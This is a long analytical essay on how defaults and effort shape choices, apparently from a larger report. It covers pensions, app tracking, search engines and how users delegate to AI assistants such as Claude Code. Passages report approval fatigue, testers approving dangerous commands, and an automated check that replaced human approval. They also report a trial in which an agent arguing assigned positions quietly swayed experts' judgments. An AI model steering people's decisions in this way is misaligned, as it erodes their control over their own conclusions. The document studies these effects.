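Daily life also involves more repetition than these experiments. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues' participants faced 120 offers to delegate and did not accept more of them as the session went on. In the rounds with losses, they even delegated slightly less over time. This suggests that the desire for control can last through an hour or so of trivial choices, but it is weak evidence about months of email. If autonomy is like most goods, as Freundt and colleagues suggest it may be, an extra decision is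 worth less to someone who already makes many, so Marta might care about the first draft of the day but not the thirtieth.

Delegating saved these participants hardly any effort, which is the most important limit of the evidence for an assistant's designers. In the shapes experiment, participants who delegated saw a screen for about two seconds while the advisor was choosing, so picking a shape themselves was probably just as quick. In the lottery experiment, participants had already spent ten rounds comparing almost identical lotteries. Participants also paid for control with money, whereas Marta spends time. If her time is worth £20 an hour, a twenty-second check uses about 11 pence of it, more than the average online participant would pay to choose a lottery. The comparison is crude, since an email is not a lottery and checking it may also catch an error. But a person could sincerely value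 control, and even pay for it in an experiment, and still give it up to avoid a little effort, so evidence about defaults matters too.

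## How often do people change a default?

Usually only a minority of people change a default in the first months after it takes effect. But the opt-out rate can pass 50% once the default starts to cost people money or a prompt makes them choose. A low opt-out rate is therefore weak evidence of what people want unless we know when it was measured and how hard it was to opt out.

### Retirement savings

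Automatic enrolment greatly raised membership of retirement plans at the four companies that Beshears and colleagues described. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001), the best-known study of automatic enrolment, covers a large US company. Plan membership there was 86% among employees hired after automatic enrolment began, compared with 49% among those hired in the year before. Many of the new employees also kept the default contribution rate and investment fund, a combination few earlier employees had chosen.

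Joining a plan is only the first step towards having savings, however. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic increases in contributions, or both. They compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Projecting from each employee's first year, as the early research would suggest, they estimated that saving rose by an average of 2.6% of income. When they also counted job changes, withdrawals and later decisions, the estimate fell to 0.6%. For someone who earns $50,000, that is $300 a year instead of $1,300.

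One reason is that people who had to sign up gradually did so, and raised their contributions faster than people the firm had enrolled. Much of the default's effect was therefore to make people save earlier. Another reason, unrelated to employees' preferences, is that many left before they had worked long enough to keep all of their employer's contributions.

Employees also rejected the automatic increases far more often than researchers had thought. An earlier study put acceptance at about 85%, but in all but one of its plans the data ended before the first increase was due. In 21 plans where Choi and colleagues had data covering the increases, 43% of employees accepted the first, 36% the second and 29% the third, so 57% had opted out by the first increase. The two studies covered different plans, and acceptance was higher, at 60% to 63%, among customers of the investment company Vanguard.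 Even so, people seem much more willing to leave a default when it is about to reduce their pay than when it is only a plan for next year.

British workers did not opt out significantly more often as the minimum default contribution rose from 2% of income to 8%. But the employer's contribution, which they would have lost by opting out, rose from 1% to 3% over the same period, so they had more reason to stay.

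American employees could also take their money out when they changed jobs. Those who left a firm took 42% of the money in their accounts as cash. Some did not choose to, because the law allows employers to pay out accounts of less than $1,000 unless the employee asks to move the money elsewhere.

### The average effect and its spread

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 comparisons between people who had to opt in to something and people who had to opt out of it, with 73,675 participants in all. In the 38 comparisons with a yes-or-no outcome, making an option the default raised the share of people who took it by an average of 27 percentage points. Across all 58, which also included outcomes such as the amount donated, the effect was 0.68 standard deviations. That is medium-sized by the usual convention and about twice the effect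 that other researchers have found for wording on risky choices. Even with an effect this large, most people could still be consistent choosers, who would pick the same option whichever was the default.

The results varied widely. The default had a statistically significant positive effect in 46 comparisons and no significant effect in ten. In two more, people took the option less often when it was the default. Chance explains only about 2% of this variation. With results this varied, a software company cannot use the average to predict how many of its users will turn off a new feature. Defaults were more powerful in consumer choices and seemed weaker in environmental ones. Jachimowicz and colleagues speculate that this is because people hold environmental preferences more strongly. They found no sign that researchers had inflated the average by leaving failed experiments unpublished. If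 anything, large effects seemed to be missing.

### App tracking

Until April 2021, iPhone apps could track an adult's activity across other companies' apps unless the user found the setting that stopped them. Apple then introduced App Tracking Transparency, a rule that required apps to ask for permission first. Kraft, Skiera and Koschella (2023) measured the result in *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage*, using advertising data from 19 countries. In the United States, the share of ads on Apple devices that went to trackable users fell from 74% on 1 April 2021 to 17% a year later. On Android phones, which the rule did not cover, the share stayed at about 94%.

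The 17% is the product of four shares (0.93 × 0.54 × 0.93 × 0.36 ≈ 0.17). Adults accounted for 93% of the ads. Of these adults, 54% had not blocked tracking requests for the whole phone. Apps asked 93% of that group, and 36% of those asked agreed.

Under the old default, 21% of adults had opted out. After the change, 46% blocked all requests in advance, and 64% of the others refused when an app asked, so about 81% would have refused in one of these ways if apps had asked everyone they could. These are shares of advertising, so they give more weight to people who see more ads, and one of the researchers runs an advertising technology company, but neither fact could plausibly account for so large a change. Evidently, many people who had left the old default alone were willing to tap a button to avoid tracking but not to search for a setting.

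Apple's wording probably added to the refusals. Its prompt for other companies' apps asks whether the user will let the app "track" her, while its prompt for its own personalised ads uses more positive language and makes the option to accept more prominent. In *ATT vs. Personalized Ads*, Baviskar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) showed 11,000 iPhone users in the United States and Britain one of the two prompts, with the name of a randomly chosen app. 13% said they would accept the tracking prompt, compared with 25% for the friendlier one. Among people who had said they liked personalised ads, the tracking prompt lowered acceptance by 15 percentage points. It also made people more likely to believe, wrongly, that accepting would reveal their location. Two of the five researchers work at Meta, whose apps have to use the tracking prompt, and participants only reported what they would do. Three-quarters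 of those shown the friendlier prompt still declined it, so the word "track" cannot explain most of the refusals.

Published opt-in rates for tracking range from 4% to 50%, partly because companies count different people. IAPP's *Apple gets 4% US opt-in rate under ATT* reported a figure from the analytics company Flurry soon after Apple's App Tracking Transparency (ATT) rule began. Adjust (2026), a company that measures mobile advertising, put the worldwide rate at 38% in early 2026, up from 35% a year before. Its competitor AppsFlyer announced a rate of 50% in 2025, according to IT Brief UK's *Marketers embrace privacy, with 50% of users opting into tracking*.

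When someone blocks tracking requests for her whole phone, Apple's software records a denial for every app, even one that never asked her. AdExchanger's *ATT opt-in rates* notes that analysts cannot easily separate these denials from refusals made at an app's prompt. In *Redefining ATT opt-in measurement*, Rosenfelder explains AppsFlyer's own method, which gives an opt-in rate of 40% among users who see the prompt and 30% if people who had already blocked requests are included. Timing also seems to matter. The rate was 45% when apps asked people who had already started using them and 36% when they asked at the outset, although the apps that wait may differ in other ways.

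Opt-out rates for AI features need the same scrutiny. If a company reports that few users have stopped it from training its models on their conversations, we need to know how many users saw the setting and how the company described it.

### Search engines

Requiring people to choose a default does not always change much. For *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues recruited 2,354 people who searched the web on desktop computers, almost all with Google, and recorded their searches through a browser extension. They asked one group to choose a default search engine and then guided everyone through the steps to set it. Only 1.2% of the Google users chose Microsoft's Bing, while 14% of the Bing users chose Google.

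Most Google users stay with Google because they prefer it, but few had recent experience of Bing. The researchers offered another group of Google users money to switch to Bing for two weeks, and 58% of those offered $10 did so. When the researchers asked them to choose again after the two weeks, with no money offered, 33% of those who had switched kept Bing. Two-thirds of those who stayed with Bing said it was better than they had expected. Their original preference for Google was real, but it was based on a mistaken belief about Bing.

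Many people had no strong preference. An offer of $1 to use Bing for two weeks raised its share among Google users to 31%. An offer of $25 raised it to only 74%, so a sizeable minority did have a strong preference. Both kinds of people can stay with a default, so the number who stay doesn't show how many of them care about it.

A third group received $10 to change its default to Bing for two days, and nobody reminded them to change back afterwards. Among those who accepted, Bing's share was still 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months. Of the people asked why they had kept using Bing, 38% said they preferred it and 42% said they had forgotten or been too lazy to switch back.

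Allcott and colleagues used these results to simulate a market in which every browser starts with Bing. Bing's share would rise by 39 percentage points, but the average user would be worse off by the equivalent of $73 a year, because many people would keep using a search engine they disliked. If browsers started with Bing and asked users to choose after they had tried it, Google's share would fall by 15 points and the average user would be about as well off as before. The simulation covers only desktop searches, and its sample was richer and better educated than the US population.

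### Why people stay with a default

Suppose the company behind Marta's assistant adds a feature that sends routine replies without her approval, and turns it on for everyone. Marta leaves it on. She may not have noticed the change, or may find it too much trouble to look for the setting. She may mean to turn the feature off at the weekend, or assume the company had a good reason to turn it on. Her settings would look the same in each case, so researchers need other evidence to tell these explanations apart.

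If effort stops people from changing a default, more of them should keep it when changing it is harder. Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders rate how far the design of each experiment relied on effort, and these ratings did not predict the size of the default's effect. But they warn that hardly any of the experiments deliberately varied how hard the default was to change. Governments and companies do vary this. For example, Chile once let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later required a notarised statement.

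People can also have sensible reasons to stay in a default when changing it takes effort. Choi and colleagues describe a model by the economist Taha Choukhmane in which it costs an employee the equivalent of $250 to join a pension plan, leave it or change her contribution. If she may soon change jobs, and would then lose part of her employer's contributions, she has little to gain from acting now. She will therefore stay out of a plan she has to join and stay in one that has enrolled her, without making a mistake. The model reproduces much of what employees do.

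The effort of changing a default mainly stops people who care little about the choice, whereas inattention can also stop people who care a lot. Allcott and colleagues used this difference to separate the two, and they estimate that the effort of switching search engines is negligible but that 34% of users are persistently inattentive. A simple comparison between two of their groups supports this. After two weeks, Bing's share was 60% among people who got no reminder, but only 33% of those who had to choose again kept it. The first group's higher share is more telling because that group had accepted an easier offer and so probably included more people who were reluctant to use Bing.

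People may also see a default but not have time to think about it. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) reports four experiments, one with a nationally representative sample, in which defaults had more influence when people had to decide quickly. When people had more time, defaults had a trivial effect or none. Someone who clears her inbox between meetings is deciding quickly, so her settings and approvals may reveal less about what she wants than the same choices made with more time.

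A procrastinator has noticed the default and intends to change it but keeps putting it off, so a deadline should help her even if it leaves her with just as much to do. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) studied a company that required new employees to state within a month whether they wanted to join its pension plan. Initial enrolment was 28 percentage points higher than when employees could join whenever they liked. Within three months, the employees had reached a pattern of saving that took 30 months to develop without the deadline. This suggests that many of the employees who had not joined when there was no deadline wanted to, and were only slow to do so.

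A deadline also attracts attention, so this result alone cannot rule out inattention. Withdrawals help to separate inattention from procrastination, because a saver who never thinks about her pension would tend to leave the money where it is. Choi and colleagues cite a model in which people give too much weight to the present, like the person in the first section who plans a task and drops it when it is time to start. Such people put off leaving a savings plan because leaving takes effort now, but spend the money when a change of job lets them withdraw it. The large sums that employees took as cash fit this account, although the employees may simply have needed money between jobs.

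People often take a default as a recommendation from whoever set it. The evidence for this is cleaner, because researchers can vary who appears to have set the default without changing how much effort it takes to change it. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite experiments by Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers in which defaults had less influence on people who distrusted the person or organisation behind them. Across the 58 comparisons that Jachimowicz and colleagues analysed, defaults had more effect when coders judged that the design conveyed a recommendation. They also had more effect when people were likely to see the default as something they already had and would lose by changing it, but this result was less robust.

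If Marta keeps the new feature because she trusts the company's judgement, she has in a sense delegated the choice to the company. Whether that serves her depends on whether the company chose the setting for her benefit. If she never noticed the feature, she hasn't delegated anything.

### The privacy paradox

*Data Privacy and Digital Demand* describes the "data privacy paradox" as a disconnect between the concern people express about privacy and what they do to protect it. Some of the best-known evidence comes from an experiment conducted while thousands of MIT students were signing up for digital wallets. Athey, Catalini and Tucker first reported it in 2017, and the journal version is *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026). When the researchers offered a free pizza in return for friends' email addresses, students became much less likely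 to protect their friends' privacy.

The researchers also changed the order in which the wallets appeared. This small change affected which wallet students adopted, often against their stated privacy preferences. Giving students more information about the trade-offs did not bring their choices closer to those preferences. Athey and colleagues conclude that the usual safeguard, in which companies notify people and let them choose, is unlikely to protect them.

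In *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (2021), the legal scholar Daniel Solove replies that there is no paradox. People who say in a survey that they value privacy are expressing a general attitude, but handing over an email address is a decision about one piece of information, one recipient and one set of risks. A student can care deeply about privacy and still think that a friend's university address is hardly secret and that researchers at her own university are unlikely to misuse it. Her choice reflects her view of that risk, so we cannot infer from it how much she values privacy in general. Solove also argues that people could not manage their privacy separately with every company that holds their data, so their failure to try is poor evidence that they do not care.

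This reply works well for the pizza but not for the order of the wallets. A wallet carries the same risks wherever it appears on the screen, so a student's assessment of those risks cannot explain why its position affected her choice. The order effect does not help Solove's opponents much either, because a pick that can change with the order of a list is not a reliable measure of how much a student values privacy.

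Solove's distinction could also excuse almost anything. If no particular choice counts against a general value, people could claim to hold any value they liked. The distinction is more convincing if people act on the value when it is easy to do so. When Apple reduced the effort of refusing app tracking to one tap, most Americans refused, much as their stated concern about privacy would predict.

But refusing was also free for users. Kraft and colleagues estimate that publishers' advertising revenue from American Apple users fell by about 21%, but users did not bear that loss directly. The prompt resembles the polls that offered people more control without mentioning any drawback, whereas people offered the pizza had to give up something small to keep their privacy. People protected their privacy when it took one tap, and often did not when it meant searching through the settings or giving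 up the pizza. Someone with a sincere but mild preference for privacy would behave this way, and a survey that measures whether she cares, but not how much, cannot distinguish her from someone who cares deeply.

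## How much do users hand over to AI assistants?

Users hand over a lot of work to AI assistants, but they keep more of the decisions about what to do. They also describe their use as more collaborative than it looks in company records. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude and can study both what its users say and what they do. The company gains when people delegate more, so its interpretations deserve some caution, but few outsiders have comparable data.

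### How professionals describe their use

For *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer*, Anthropic (2025) had an AI system interview 1,250 professionals for 10 to 15 minutes each. Anthropic recruited 1,000 from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative work, all through websites that pay people for small online tasks. Of those interviewed, 65% described AI's main role as augmentation, meaning it works on a task with them, and 35% as automation, meaning it does the task for them. In the company's records of conversations with Claude, however, 47% of tasks involved augmentation and 49% automation, and the rest fitted neither category.

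The interviewees may differ from the people in the usage data, as Anthropic points out. They may also rework Claude's answers after the chat ends, or use different companies' assistants for different tasks. In any of these cases, the interviewees could be describing their habits accurately. But Anthropic also suggests that people may misreport how they work, or feel they are collaborating when their conversations look more like delegation. Anthropic could not tell which of these explanations apply because it did not compare the interviewees' answers with their own conversations.

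The 65% is also a share of people, while the 47% is a share of tasks. Suppose everyone has the same number of conversations, and 65 of 100 users collaborate in 60% of theirs while the other 35 collaborate in 23%. Then 65% of users can truthfully say they mainly collaborate, yet only about 47% of all conversations are collaborative (0.65 × 60% + 0.35 × 23%).

Anthropic's categories probably also widen the gap. A conversation counts as automation whether the user gives an order and takes the result or keeps asking for changes, for example by telling Claude to make an email more casual. Many people would call the second kind collaboration. In the August 2025 data behind the comparison, simple orders made up 39 of automation's 49 percentage points, so exchanges with repeated changes must have made up about 10. If those counted as collaboration, its share would rise from 47% to 57%, and more than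 half of the gap would disappear.

The size of the gap depends on the month too, as figures from Anthropic (2026) show:

| Share of conversations on Claude's website | January 2025 | August 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 56% | 47% | 52% |
| Automation | 41% | 49% | 45% |
| Simple orders (part of automation) | 27% | 39% | 32% |

Anthropic suggests that new features, such as a memory of past conversations, may have encouraged collaboration in the autumn. People's wish for control probably didn't fall and partly recover within a year, so these shares must also reflect what the product makes easy. Among businesses that build Claude into their own software, Anthropic's Economic Index report of September 2025 classified 77% of use as automation, compared with about 50% on the website. A developer at such a business can decide once how much to delegate, and that decision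 then applies to thousands of later uses.

Some interviewees may also have wanted to look less dependent on AI than they were. Among those from the general workforce, 69% mentioned the social stigma of using AI at work. A fact-checker who had heard a colleague say they hated AI told the interviewer, "I don't tell anyone my process."

### Wanting control and letting go of it

According to Anthropic, all 125 creative professionals mentioned wanting to stay in control of what they made, but many also acknowledged that the AI sometimes made creative decisions. One artist described the split as "60% AI, 40% my ideas", and a musician admitted that a plugin was mostly in control.

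The artist may still have control in the sense of a veto, since nobody else decides which pictures to show. The musician's remark is harder to explain away, because it began with "I hate to admit it", which suggests the musician wanted more control than they had. Competition may be part of the reason. Another artist worried about having to keep using generative AI "just to keep up in the marketplace". Someone in that position may not have the option of making everything by hand and still earning a living.

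All 125 creatives raised the subject of control, which is also suspicious. Anthropic gave its AI interviewer hypotheses about each group in advance, so the interviewer may have steered the conversation towards it. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people* covers a much larger round of interviews, with 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries. The news site DIGIT reports that 21.9% of them named autonomy and agency as a concern, fewer than the 26.7% who named unreliability. People can want control without worrying that they will lose it, but this much lower share is a reason not to treat the creatives' unanimity as typical.

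The 125 scientists, by contrast, wanted to hand over more than they did. They uniformly wanted AI that could generate hypotheses and design experiments, but they mostly used it for reviewing literature, coding and writing. The main obstacle, in 79% of their interviews, was that they did not trust AI to be reliable. One security researcher complained that having to check every detail "defeats the purpose" of using an agent. These scientists kept the core of their research partly because they doubted that AI could do it well, so anyone judging by their behaviour alone would overestimate how much of it they wanted to keep.

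### Heavy delegators

Anthropic's Economic Index report of June 2026 avoids the problem of different samples by linking people's survey answers to their own use of Claude. Anthropic invited a random sample of Claude users to take the survey, which it launched in April. It then sampled up to 20 sessions per person from mid-May to early June and excluded anyone with fewer than five, which left about 9,700 people. It calculated each person's automation share, the proportion of their sampled sessions in which Claude did the task with little input from them.

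Respondents said how they expected AI to affect six aspects of their work over the next year: pay, job security, the chance of finding a new job, meaning, autonomy and human interaction. People with higher automation shares were more likely to expect a positive effect on each, including autonomy. The link was strongest for pay and finding a new job.

This suggests that handing over tasks doesn't usually feel like losing control. A manager who no longer writes her own status reports may well feel she has more say over her day, even though she makes fewer decisions about the reports. But the survey questions were about the coming year, so the answers are partly forecasts. They also concern autonomy at work, and someone could gain freedom there while leaving more private decisions to an assistant than she would like.

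People who are already enthusiastic about AI may delegate more, so the result does not show that delegating makes people optimistic. Anthropic adjusted for how long each person had used Claude, on the assumption that early adopters are keener, and the estimates hardly changed. Length of use is a crude measure of enthusiasm, since some people sign up early only because their employer tells them to. Anthropic accepts that it cannot rule out selection entirely. People who tried delegating and disliked it may also have left Claude, or may use it too rarely to be in the sample.

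The sample was unusual in other ways too. About 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers, and 23% were managers, compared with 7%. Only 12% were women. Their automation share was 7.3 percentage points lower than that of men in similar occupations, so a more balanced sample would probably show less delegation.

Self-reports are especially weak evidence about skills. Most respondents (68%) said they were learning more with AI, and heavy delegators said so about as often as everyone else. Anthropic points out that people's skills can erode even while they report learning more. Marta could sincerely say that she was learning a lot from the assignments her assistant wrote, then find out in the exam that she had not learned much.

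The survey ended by asking what people hoped an economy shaped by AI would look like in ten years. Over half of those who answered expressed some hope for collaboration or meaningful work, and just over half hoped AI would automate the tedious parts of their jobs. These hopes are compatible, and some people must have held both, since each group is a majority. The first figure probably overstates the demand for collaboration itself, because Anthropic's classifier grouped it with hopes that one's career would still matter and that new industries would create jobs.

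### Thirteen rounds or one prompt

How much people delegate also varies with the product they use. The June report compares Claude's chat app and Cowork, a related product, with Claude Code, an agent that writes software, runs commands and edits files. In chat and Cowork, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 exchanges, while the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post contained one human prompt.

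Anthropic also had a classifier rate how much Claude decided for itself in each conversation, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Claude Code conversations scored 0.37 points higher on average. About two-thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more for the same kinds of work, and the rest because they asked for different kinds of work. More capable models do not explain the whole difference, because Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher when Anthropic compared only conversations with its Sonnet models.

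Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. But people were not assigned to products at random. A writer who cares about every phrase has reason to use the chat app, while someone who needs forty product descriptions by noon has reason to use Claude Code. The number of rounds is also an imperfect measure of control, since a user may spend thirteen rounds trying to remove the same cliché or put two pages of instructions in a single prompt.

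### Approving the steps

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for permission by default before it ran commands or changed files. Users accepted 93% of these prompts early in the year, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% by August. However, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

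Most commands are routine and safe, so a rate of 97% does not by itself show carelessness, and neither did Marta's fifty approvals. Better evidence comes from an Anthropic study that presented paid testers with clearly dangerous commands during a coding session. Most testers approved them, and they did worse as sessions grew longer. The testers had less reason to be careful than ordinary users because they were not working on their own projects, but their decline during a session is hard to explain without some kind of fatigue.

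Many users had already decided that the prompts were not worth their time. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to cover almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. Unlike Marta, these users gave up part of a veto they could have kept. They also actively left the default, which most employees in the pension studies did not do in their first months.

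Experienced users let Claude Code proceed without approval more often, but they also interrupt it more often, as Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports. They seem to have replaced a check before every step with general supervision, so approving fewer steps doesn't show that they had stopped caring about control. Growing trust may explain the change. Alternatively, people may be adjusting the settings to suit their preferences as they get to know the tool, an explanation that appears in Anthropic's text as reposted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

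In August, Anthropic changed the default on its individual and team plans. Instead of asking the user to approve each action, an automated check now reviews them all and blocks those that look risky. In October the company announced the same change for most of its other apps. Its main reason was that people approve prompts out of habit, and that the automated check caught more of the dangerous actions than people did. Users can switch back, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

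This is a good argument if people want approval prompts only to prevent harm. It is weaker for people who want to decide for themselves even when that does not improve the result, as many participants in the control experiments did. The change also makes future behaviour harder to interpret. If few users return to manual approval, they may prefer the automated check or may only be keeping the new default.

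### Guarding the plan

A user can have good reasons to examine a plan and then approve its steps almost automatically. Suppose she needs three minutes to read a plan, and approving one she would have rejected on reading wastes 30 minutes. If 39% of plans are of that kind, reading a plan saves her 0.39 × 30 = 11.7 minutes on average. A permission prompt takes her 20 seconds to read, and an unwanted command takes a minute to undo. If 3% of commands are unwanted, reading a prompt saves her 0.03 × 60 = 1.8 seconds on average, so she is better off approving it unread.

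The calculation changes if a command can do lasting damage. If one command in 5,000 destroys a week's work, or 40 hours, reading each prompt saves another 144,000 / 5,000 = 28.8 seconds on average, which makes it worth the effort. But she may approve thousands of commands before she meets a disastrous one, and until then she will conclude from experience that reading is a waste of time. Approving by habit can therefore be a mistake even when it is a reasonable response to what she has seen.

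People also tend to know more about their aims than about the commands needed to achieve them. An accountant, for example, may know exactly which rules her program has to enforce without being able to judge a line of its code. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier listed the important decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work.

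Users who knew more about the task handed over more work at a time, so people don't delegate only because they can't code. A typical prompt from a novice led Claude to take about five actions, compared with 12 for an expert. Experts can describe what they want more precisely, so they may have less need to supervise each step.

The leading AI companies seem to divide the work similarly. Their agents write much of their code, but in a risk assessment, the evaluator METR found no evidence that any of four leading labs relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions (cited in *rTaste*, 2026).

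Even so, the 39% and the 3% measure different things. A user who rejects a plan may only be adding a detail or changing their mind, whereas someone who refuses a command usually wants to stop it. People who ask for a plan have probably also decided that the task is worth discussing. The figures fit the "bounded autonomy" that Wheeler and colleagues described, but they do not show how many users would ask for it.

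### Whose judgement is in the plan?

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) notes that people usually assume an expert working with an agent still makes the decisions that matter. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomised trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what a policy or treatment changes. The participants used Claude Code to analyse data on an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended whether to expand or end the programme.

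The participants had to make four decisions about method, each with two defensible answers. One, described in *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), was whether to measure a farm's productivity by its yield per hectare or by its yield relative to operating costs. For each decision, a coin flip determined which answer the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for that answer. The participants did not know about the coin flips.

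Participants sided with the agent 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Switching the agent's side changed the share choosing a given answer by 72 percentage points, so on average at most 28% of participants would have chosen the same answer whichever side the agent took. The choice of method affected the result. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's four assigned positions alone correctly predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

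Participants who went along with the agent were not necessarily wrong, since both answers were defensible. Some may have been happy to delegate. In 39% of decisions they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, according to the German site KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). But when participants had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time. They seem not to have noticed how much they deferred, or at least did not say so. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent when explaining their choices, although 77% repeated its arguments.

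They may have gained speed and quality in return. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that analyses done with the agent took a median of 65 minutes and 6% had serious flaws, compared with 90 minutes and 55% without it. The researchers did not assign people to the two groups at random, so the agent may not explain the whole difference.

The 86% is probably higher than it would be in ordinary work, because the agent had instructions to argue for one side and the participants were new to the subject of farming. But an agent without such instructions is not neutral either. KIberblick reports that it chose the same five options in 91% of test runs, so analysts who defer to it would tend to reach the same conclusions without consulting one another. The trial is also a reason to be careful with the finding that users make 70% of planning decisions. If a user adopts the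 agent's suggestion and states it as her own, a classifier reading the transcript may credit the decision to her, and she may also believe it was hers.

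## What can be inferred from a choice or a statement?

How much we can infer from a setting that a user has left alone depends on how hard it was to change. In a simple model, she changes it only if the benefit she would get is greater than the effort required.

Suppose an assistant has two settings, "ask me first" and "act automatically". Of every 100 users, 70 prefer to be asked and 30 prefer automatic action. We can measure how much a user values her preferred setting by the most time she would spend to get it, which is spread evenly from 0 to 10 minutes in both groups. Switching takes 8 minutes, because users have to find the setting and work out what it does, so only the fifth of each group who would spend more than 8 minutes would ever switch.

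| | Default: act automatically | Default: ask me first |
|---|---|---|
| Users who switch | 14 (of the 70 who want to be asked) | 6 (of the 30 who want automatic action) |
| Users who end up with automatic action | 86 | 6 |
| Users who end up being asked | 14 | 94 |

A company that started everyone on automatic could truthfully report that 86% of its users had kept it, even though 56 of every 86 who kept it (65%) would rather be asked. If a user switches, we can infer that she prefers the other setting and that having it is worth more than 8 minutes to her, but if she stays, we can infer only that she either likes the default or doesn't dislike it enough to spend 8 minutes changing it.

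Now suppose the company also runs a survey. Either answer takes the same effort to give, so all 70 people who prefer to be asked say so, although only 14 of them have changed the setting. Everyone in the model has answered honestly and acted sensibly. The gap between 70% and 14% arises because the survey measures which setting people prefer, while switching depends on whether they prefer it strongly enough to make the effort of changing it. Real surveys have other faults, but a gap of this size can arise without them.

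The model is consistent with two explanations of the 8 minutes. Users may really need that long to read the help pages, or the switch may take a few seconds and users who overlook it or put it off only behave as if it took 8 minutes. Goldin and Reck, in *Optimal defaults with normative ambiguity*, find that nobody can determine the best policy without knowing which explanation is true, because the two tend to imply opposite policies.

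The example of the 100 users shows why. If the effort of switching is real, the asking default wastes 144 minutes in total: 24 people miss out on automatic action worth an average of 4 minutes to them, and 6 people spend 8 minutes each on switching. The automatic default wastes 336 minutes, and forcing everyone to choose would waste 800, at 8 minutes each. In that case, the best policy is the default that the fewest people will leave. If the effort is not real, a forced choice wastes almost nothing and gives all 100 users what they want, while the asking default still leaves 24 of them with the wrong setting. In either case, the company would see the same 14 people leave the automatic default and the same 6 leave the asking default.

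### Consistent choosers

A company cannot see its users' preferences, but it can set the assistant to act automatically by default for one group of new users and to ask first by default for a similar group. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, showed how to estimate preferences from such a comparison even though each person faces only one default.

Their method relies on consistent choosers, who choose the same option whatever the default. If nobody picks an option just because it is not the default, anyone who leaves a default is a consistent chooser. In the example, the consistent choosers who want to be asked are the 14% who leave the automatic default, and those who want automatic action are the 6% who leave the asking default. Consistent choosers therefore make up 20% of users, and 70% of them (14/20) want to be asked.

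That figure is also correct for all 100 users, including the 80 who would keep any default, because benefits had the same range in both groups, so an equal share of each switched.

The estimate fails if one group has more at stake. Suppose the benefits of the 70 who want to be asked range from 0 to 16 minutes, perhaps because one bad email could lose them a client, while those of the other 30 still range from 0 to 10. Half of the first group now has a benefit above 8 minutes, so 35 people leave the automatic default, while six still leave the asking default. The estimate becomes 35/41, or 85%, although the true share is still 70%. The 85% is correct for the consistent choosers, but it overstates how common the preference for being asked is among all users, because people who want to be asked are now more likely to be consistent choosers.

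The company could not detect the error from these results. It would see the same 35% and 6% if 85% of its users wanted to be asked and both groups felt equally strongly. Without a further assumption, it can conclude only that the share of users who want to be asked lies between 35% and 94%, the shares who end up being asked under the two defaults.

The company could learn more by making the setting easier to change. If switching took 2 minutes instead of 8, about 61 of the 70 and 24 of the 30 would leave a default they disliked, and the estimate would fall from 85% to 72%. Only about 59% of the people who became consistent choosers because switching was quicker would want to be asked, so the company would know not to apply the 85% to everyone. Goldin and Reck propose making comparisons of this kind with anything that affects how easily people follow a default but not what they prefer, which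 might include time pressure.

Two other assumptions can fail. Some users may distrust the company so much that they reject whatever default it sets. They would leave both defaults at the same rate, which pulls the estimate towards 50%. Other users may choose consistently because of a mistaken belief. For example, a user who believes that approval delays every email by an hour may choose automatic action under either default, and the method will count that as her preference.

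Goldin and Reck applied the method to the pension plan that Madrian and Shea had studied. Adding the 49.1% who signed up under the old default to the 14.1% who opted out under the new one gives 63.2% consistent choosers, and 77.7% of them (49.1/63.2) preferred to be in the plan. The other 36.8% followed the default, so any estimate for the whole workforce depends on an assumption about them:

| Assumption about employees who follow the default | Share of them who prefer to be in the plan | Share of all employees who do |
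|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 49–86% |
| They have the same preferences as consistent choosers | 78% | 78% |
| They have the same preferences as consistent choosers of the same pay, age, sex and race | 71% | 75% |
| Among similar employees, they are the ones with less at stake | 56% | 69% |

Under each of the last three assumptions, most employees wanted to be in the plan. The 78% is probably too high, because well-paid employees were more likely both to choose consistently and to prefer the plan. Employees under 30 who earned less than $20,000 mostly preferred to stay out. This could be short-sighted, but many of them may have judged their situation correctly, because groups with less interest in the plan also tended to leave the company within two years, before they could keep the employer's contributions.

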